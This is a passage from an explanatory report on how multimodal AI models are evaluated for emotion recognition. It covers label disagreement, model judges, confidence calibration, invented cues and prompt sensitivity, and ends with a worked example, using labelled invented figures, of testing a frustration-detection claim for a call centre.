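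This seems to conflict with EmoBench-M, where Gemini 3.0 Pro did best on the social tasks. Guessing scores higher on those tasks, but that explains only part of the difference. If guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%, the model still scored 70% on social tasks, 60% on basic ones and 53% on conversational ones. The kind of question probably matters more. Most of EmoBench-M's social questions are about whether a clip is humorous or sarcastic, which a model may be able to tell from the words alone. At Luo and colleagues' highest level, a model may have to find which event in a conversation caused an emotion and write out the answer.

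A model cannot reason its way past an emotional cue that it missed or never received. Zhang and colleagues describe a clip of a frightened person that Video-LLaMA2 labelled neutral because it had not detected small changes in the face. Qwen2.5-Omni narrowed the answer to fear or surprise, then chose the wrong one. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a character's fear because the evidence was in the audio, which it had not received.

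## What the tests of multimodal models leave uncertain

The same multimodal model can score several points higher or lower on an emotion benchmark if the labels, judge or instructions change. This difference is often larger than the gap between neighbouring models in a ranking.

### One answer or a spread of answers

The labels in many image collections leave out other emotions a viewer could reasonably feel, because annotators saw each picture with one suggested emotion, such as awe, and said whether they felt it. For *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) relabelled 10,344 images from two such collections by asking 20 people per image to choose every emotion they felt from a list of eight.

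The most common answer matched the original label for only 48% of the images. This figure probably exaggerates the faults of the original collections, because the researchers chose many images on which at least one of three models had disagreed with the label. But when new participants saw 120 images with conflicting labels, they preferred the new label 57% of the time and the old one 30%. Annotators also disagreed with one another. For just over half of the images, no emotion received more than ten of the 20 possible votes.

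OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, naming the most common emotion for 51.1% of the images, compared with 44.5% on the original labels. About half of this gain came from ties. About 9% of the images had two or more emotions tied for most common, and the new scoring accepted any of them. When only one of the tied emotions, chosen at random, counted as correct, GPT-5 scored 47.9%. The new labels also changed the ranking. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher than GPT-5.1 on the original labels (43.1% to 41.1%) but lower on the new ones (44.9% to 48.1%).

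Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the whole spread of answers. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly people would feel each emotion, and the researchers compared these ratings with the annotators' votes. One of their measures was the Canberra distance:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{|a_i - b_i|}{a_i + b_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's rating for an emotion, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $b_i$ is the share of annotators who chose it. The distance runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 8. It penalizes even slight false positives heavily, since a rating of 0.1 for an emotion that no annotator chose adds a full point.

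| | Most common emotion correct | Correlation with the spread of votes | Canberra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.1% | 0.63 | 4.95 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.1% | 0.63 | 4.92 |
| GPT-4o | 45.9% | 0.63 | 4.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.6% | 0.54 | 3.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.1% | 0.52 | 4.99 |
| Half of the annotators against the other half | – | 0.70 | 2.65 |

The GPT models came close to people on correlation, and GPT-4o, the oldest, was marginally the best. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best on Canberra distance, but no model came close to people on that measure. The human figures also understate how well a model could do, because they come from comparing ten people with ten others, and small groups vary by chance. The researchers compared each model with all 20 votes.

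### The person on screen and the person watching

For images originally labelled "anger", an average of 7.2 of the 20 annotators reported fear and 4.8 reported anger. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the old labels described the emotion of the person in the picture instead of the viewer's reaction. An angry face, for example, may frighten the viewer. The survey by Wu and colleagues groups both kinds of emotion into a single task, so a high score for "visual emotion" could refer to either.

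*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,524 videos to test models separately on expressed emotion, which is what the people in a video convey, and evoked emotion, which is how the video makes viewers feel. On questions about a single video, GPT-5.4 was right 70.4% of the time for expressed emotion and 67.0% for evoked emotion. When it had to name the emotions in its own words, it did better on evoked emotion, scoring 61.5 out of 100 compared with 53.3 for expressed emotion.

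These differences may come from the videos. Each video tests only one kind of emotion, and the researchers used a face detector to assign videos with clearly visible faces to the "expressed" set. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model would distinguish what a character expresses from what the audience feels in the same scene, such as when a villain laughs and the audience is frightened.

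GPT-5.4 also helped to write the reference labels. For 2,141 of the videos, it combined other models' observations into a list of emotions, and people then checked the list. Chen and colleagues had criticised a similar method because someone checking a plausible suggestion may not think of a better one. Labels made this way may have favoured GPT-5.4 when the models named emotions freely, a task on which it scored highest of the 16 models tested.

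### Models that mark other models

Free-text answers are slow for people to mark, so many benchmarks use a model as the judge. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026), which tests emotion recognition when some of the face, body, scene or sound is missing, reports a kappa of 0.85 for agreement between its judge and people. The figure for MME-Emotion's judge is 0.86. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.80 between pairs of people marking answers on general tasks. Model judges of emotion therefore seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, although the tasks were different.

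In *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* (2025), people and GPT-4.1-mini agreed 92.9% of the time on which emotion a written explanation represented. This does not show that a judge can check the explanation against a recording, because it can correctly recognise that an explanation describes sadness even if the person in the video is relieved. MME-Emotion's judge had no access to the clips' audio, so it would miss a trembling voice if the written description of the sound left it out.

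Judges can also answer an easier question, whether a proposed emotion is plausible for a line of conversation. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that their decisions were compatible with human labels in 69% to 91% of cases, depending on the judge and the benchmark. A decision was compatible if the judge accepted an emotion that at least one annotator had chosen, or rejected one that nobody had. This counts minority opinions, but a judge that rejected every emotion could still score well. If annotators chose only one of seven emotions for a line, six of its seven decisions would be compatible.

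Letting models review one another's answers did not reliably bring their answers closer to people's. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 the anonymous answers of all three models, and asked each to argue for and against every answer before deciding. Claude, the least accurate at first, gained from the better answers, and its accuracy on the most common emotion rose from 35.1% to 38.3%. Gemini's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 41.5%, and GPT-5, the most accurate, switched to worse answers and fell from 51.1% to 47.0%.

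A commercial judge can also become unavailable, as GPT-4o had by the time Han and colleagues tested MER-R1 on MME-Emotion. Scores from before and after the change cannot go in the same ranking. If an old model scored 40 with the old judge and a new model scores 50 with the new one, the difference could be progress, more lenient marking or both. Comparisons within Han and colleagues' results are safer because one judge marked every system. But the agreement of 0.86 with experts was measured for GPT-4o, so the replacement's agreement with experts needs to be checked separately.

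Benchmark designers can reduce this problem by storing models' answers. A new judge can then mark the old answers again, which shows how much of a rise in scores comes from the marking. Designers can also choose a judge with downloadable weights and keep a copy. Either way, they need human judgments to check the judge against, and *EmoPrefer* (2025) provides a set of human preferences that covers video, sound and text.

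### Stated confidence

A model that makes many mistakes could still be useful if it gave a warning when it was unsure. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoCaliber*, tested this with VECBench, a benchmark built from six collections of images. They asked models to name an emotion and state how confident they were, then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

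$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model outputs a confidence of 90% for each image in a group and 60% of its answers are correct, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, 7 to 25 emotions | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy, positive or negative | Calibration error (points) |
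|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 28.2 | 81.2% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.0% | 49.0 | 81.5% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 40.7% | 49.2 | 77.2% | 13.8 |
| EmoCaliber | 55.0% | 13.6 | 82.0% | 4.8 |

GPT-5's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy when it only had to choose between positive and negative, but a poor one when it had to name the emotion. If its confidence erred only by being too high, it averaged about 71%, while 43% of its answers were correct.

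This weakness also appears outside emotion recognition. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a calibration error of 6.7 points on a general test where it was right 80% of the time, and 35.0 points on a harder test where it was right 50% of the time. Models seem not to lower their confidence enough on harder tasks, such as naming emotions.

EmoCaliber is a version of Qwen2.5-VL that the researchers trained to state its confidence more accurately. For a stated confidence $c$, one part of its reward was $\log c$ if the answer was right and $\log(1-c)$ if it was wrong. A model whose true chance of being right is $p$ can expect

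$$p\log c + (1-p)\log(1-c),$$

which is highest when $c = p$. Bluffing is expensive, since a wrong answer given with 95% confidence costs 3.0 and one given with 60% confidence costs 0.9.

The training greatly reduced EmoCaliber's calibration error, including on three collections not used in training, where its error was 12.2 points, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5. The training was less successful at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 71% of the time for EmoCaliber and 69% for GPT-5, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

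Even an accurate confidence figure can be hard to interpret. A confidence of 50% might mean that half of all viewers would choose a different emotion, or that the picture was too unclear for the model to classify reliably. A better camera would help only if the picture was unclear.

### Invented cues and unused ones

A model may label a person "afraid" and cite as evidence a trembling voice that is not in the recording. Standard checks for details a model has made up cover objects, so they might catch an invented telephone but would miss an invented averted gaze or aggressive tone. *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) therefore checks a model's claims about expressions, actions and sound against what can be seen and heard in the clip.

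*EmotionHallucer* (2025), a benchmark that Luo and colleagues say has 2,742 yes-or-no questions, distinguishes errors of perception, in which a model overlooks, misreads or invents a cue, from errors of interpretation, in which it describes every cue correctly but names the wrong emotion. A user can catch an invented cue by replaying the clip, but replaying it may not settle what a real cue means. *Face Is Not All You Need* also checks that an explanation agrees with the final label, but this does not rule out invented cues, because a model can invent a sob and then conclude that the speaker is sad.

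A model may also ignore the face and voice and answer from the words. In *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) report how a small model, Light-MER, performed with different inputs. The table shows results for four of their nine collections. The MER collections are labelled with basic emotions, while MOSI and MOSEI contain opinion videos labelled for sentiment.

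| Input | MER2023 | MER2024 | MOSI | MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and words | 59.3 | 58.3 | 80.5 | 80.0 |
| Faces and words | 58.8 | 56.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| Faces, sound and words | 75.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 77.2 |

The model did much better on basic emotions when it had both face and voice, but slightly better on the opinion videos without one of them. A high score on opinion videos is therefore poor evidence that a model can read faces or voices. Zheng and colleagues do not give a score for words alone, which would show how much the transcript contributes. Another useful check is to remove the sound and repeat the question, because a model that still mentions a trembling voice is not basing that answer on the audio.

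### Asking again

Luo and colleagues tested how much instructions affect scores by comparing ordinary prompts with longer ones that guided the model through what the person might believe, want and feel. On a task about why a speaker's feelings changed, GPT-4o's score rose from 25.8 to 42.3 with the longer prompts. On judging sentiment from facial expressions, the smaller model VideoLLaMA3 fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, while GPT-4o rose from 70.2% to 74.0%, so GPT-4o's lead grew from 8 points to 20.

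These prompts added guidance, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone merely rephrases a question.

A model may give different answers for the same clip on different tries, even with identical instructions. Gemini 3.0 Pro recognised the emotion in 72% of the acted sentences from RAVDESS. If it always failed on the same clips, it would get 72% of all the clips right three times in a row. If its errors fell at random, that figure would be $0.72^3$, or 37%. A single-try score cannot show where in this range a model falls, and a company that scores each call once would not notice the inconsistency.

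### Testing a claim about frustrated customers

Suppose a supplier tells a call centre that "this model detects customer frustration". The model receives the audio and transcript of each call. The figures in this example are invented, but a buyer could collect real ones.

The buyer first has to decide what counts as frustration. If the aim is to find callers who feel frustrated, the best available label is their own rating, collected straight after the call. Callers could rate their frustration from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counting as frustrated. Paying people to listen to the calls and rate them would be easier, but observers' ratings can be a poor guide to what speakers feel, as El-Tawil and colleagues found with unscripted monologues.

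The calls should be a random sample from several weeks, including the ambiguous ones, and none should come from customers whose calls the supplier used for training. Some callers will ignore the survey, and frustrated callers may be more likely or less likely than others to answer it. The buyer can also run the model on the calls of people who didn't answer. If it flags a very different share of those calls than of the surveyed ones, the survey has probably missed a particular kind of caller.

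Suppose the buyer obtains ratings for 2,000 calls, and 200 callers (10%) report frustration. The model flags 300 calls, 120 of them from frustrated callers. It finds 60% of the frustrated callers, but 180 of its 300 flags (60%) are wrong because calm callers are far more common, as with the scowls in the earlier calculation.

The buyer then needs to know what the sound adds. To find out, the buyer can compare the full model with the same model scoring only the transcripts, and with a simple program that uses only call records, such as waiting time and the number of previous complaints. Each version flags 300 calls so that the comparison is fair.

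| Version | Frustrated callers found, out of 200 | Other callers flagged, out of 1,800 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and words | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| Words alone | 110 | 190 | 37% |
| Call records alone | 70 | 230 | 23% |
| Random choice | 30 | 270 | 10% |

Suppose the full version, with sound, found 25 callers that the transcript version missed, and the transcript version found 15 that the full version missed. The sound seems to help find ten more callers, but this could be luck, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time.

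Next, the buyer should compare misses and false alarms by sex, age, accent and first language. The sample is too small for some of these comparisons. If 15% of callers are not native speakers, only about 30 of them will be frustrated, and a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take roughly 370 frustrated callers from this group, or 3,700 calls from non-native speakers at the same rate of frustration.

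The buyer should also run every call through the model several times with slightly different instructions and count how many flags change. Someone should listen to a sample of the flagged calls to check for the sighs or raised voices listed in the model's output. If the output includes confidence scores, about 80% of the callers scored as 80% likely to be frustrated should have said that they were.

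Before seeing any results, the buyer should write down what would refute the claim. The claim to detect frustration in the call would fail if the model found no more frustrated callers than the call records did, because it would then be predicting who is usually frustrated. The model passes this test easily, finding 120 frustrated callers where the records find 70. A claim to detect frustration in the voice needs a harder test, such as finding at least 20 more callers than the transcript version. The model finds only ten more, so the buyer has no good reason to pay for voice analysis.
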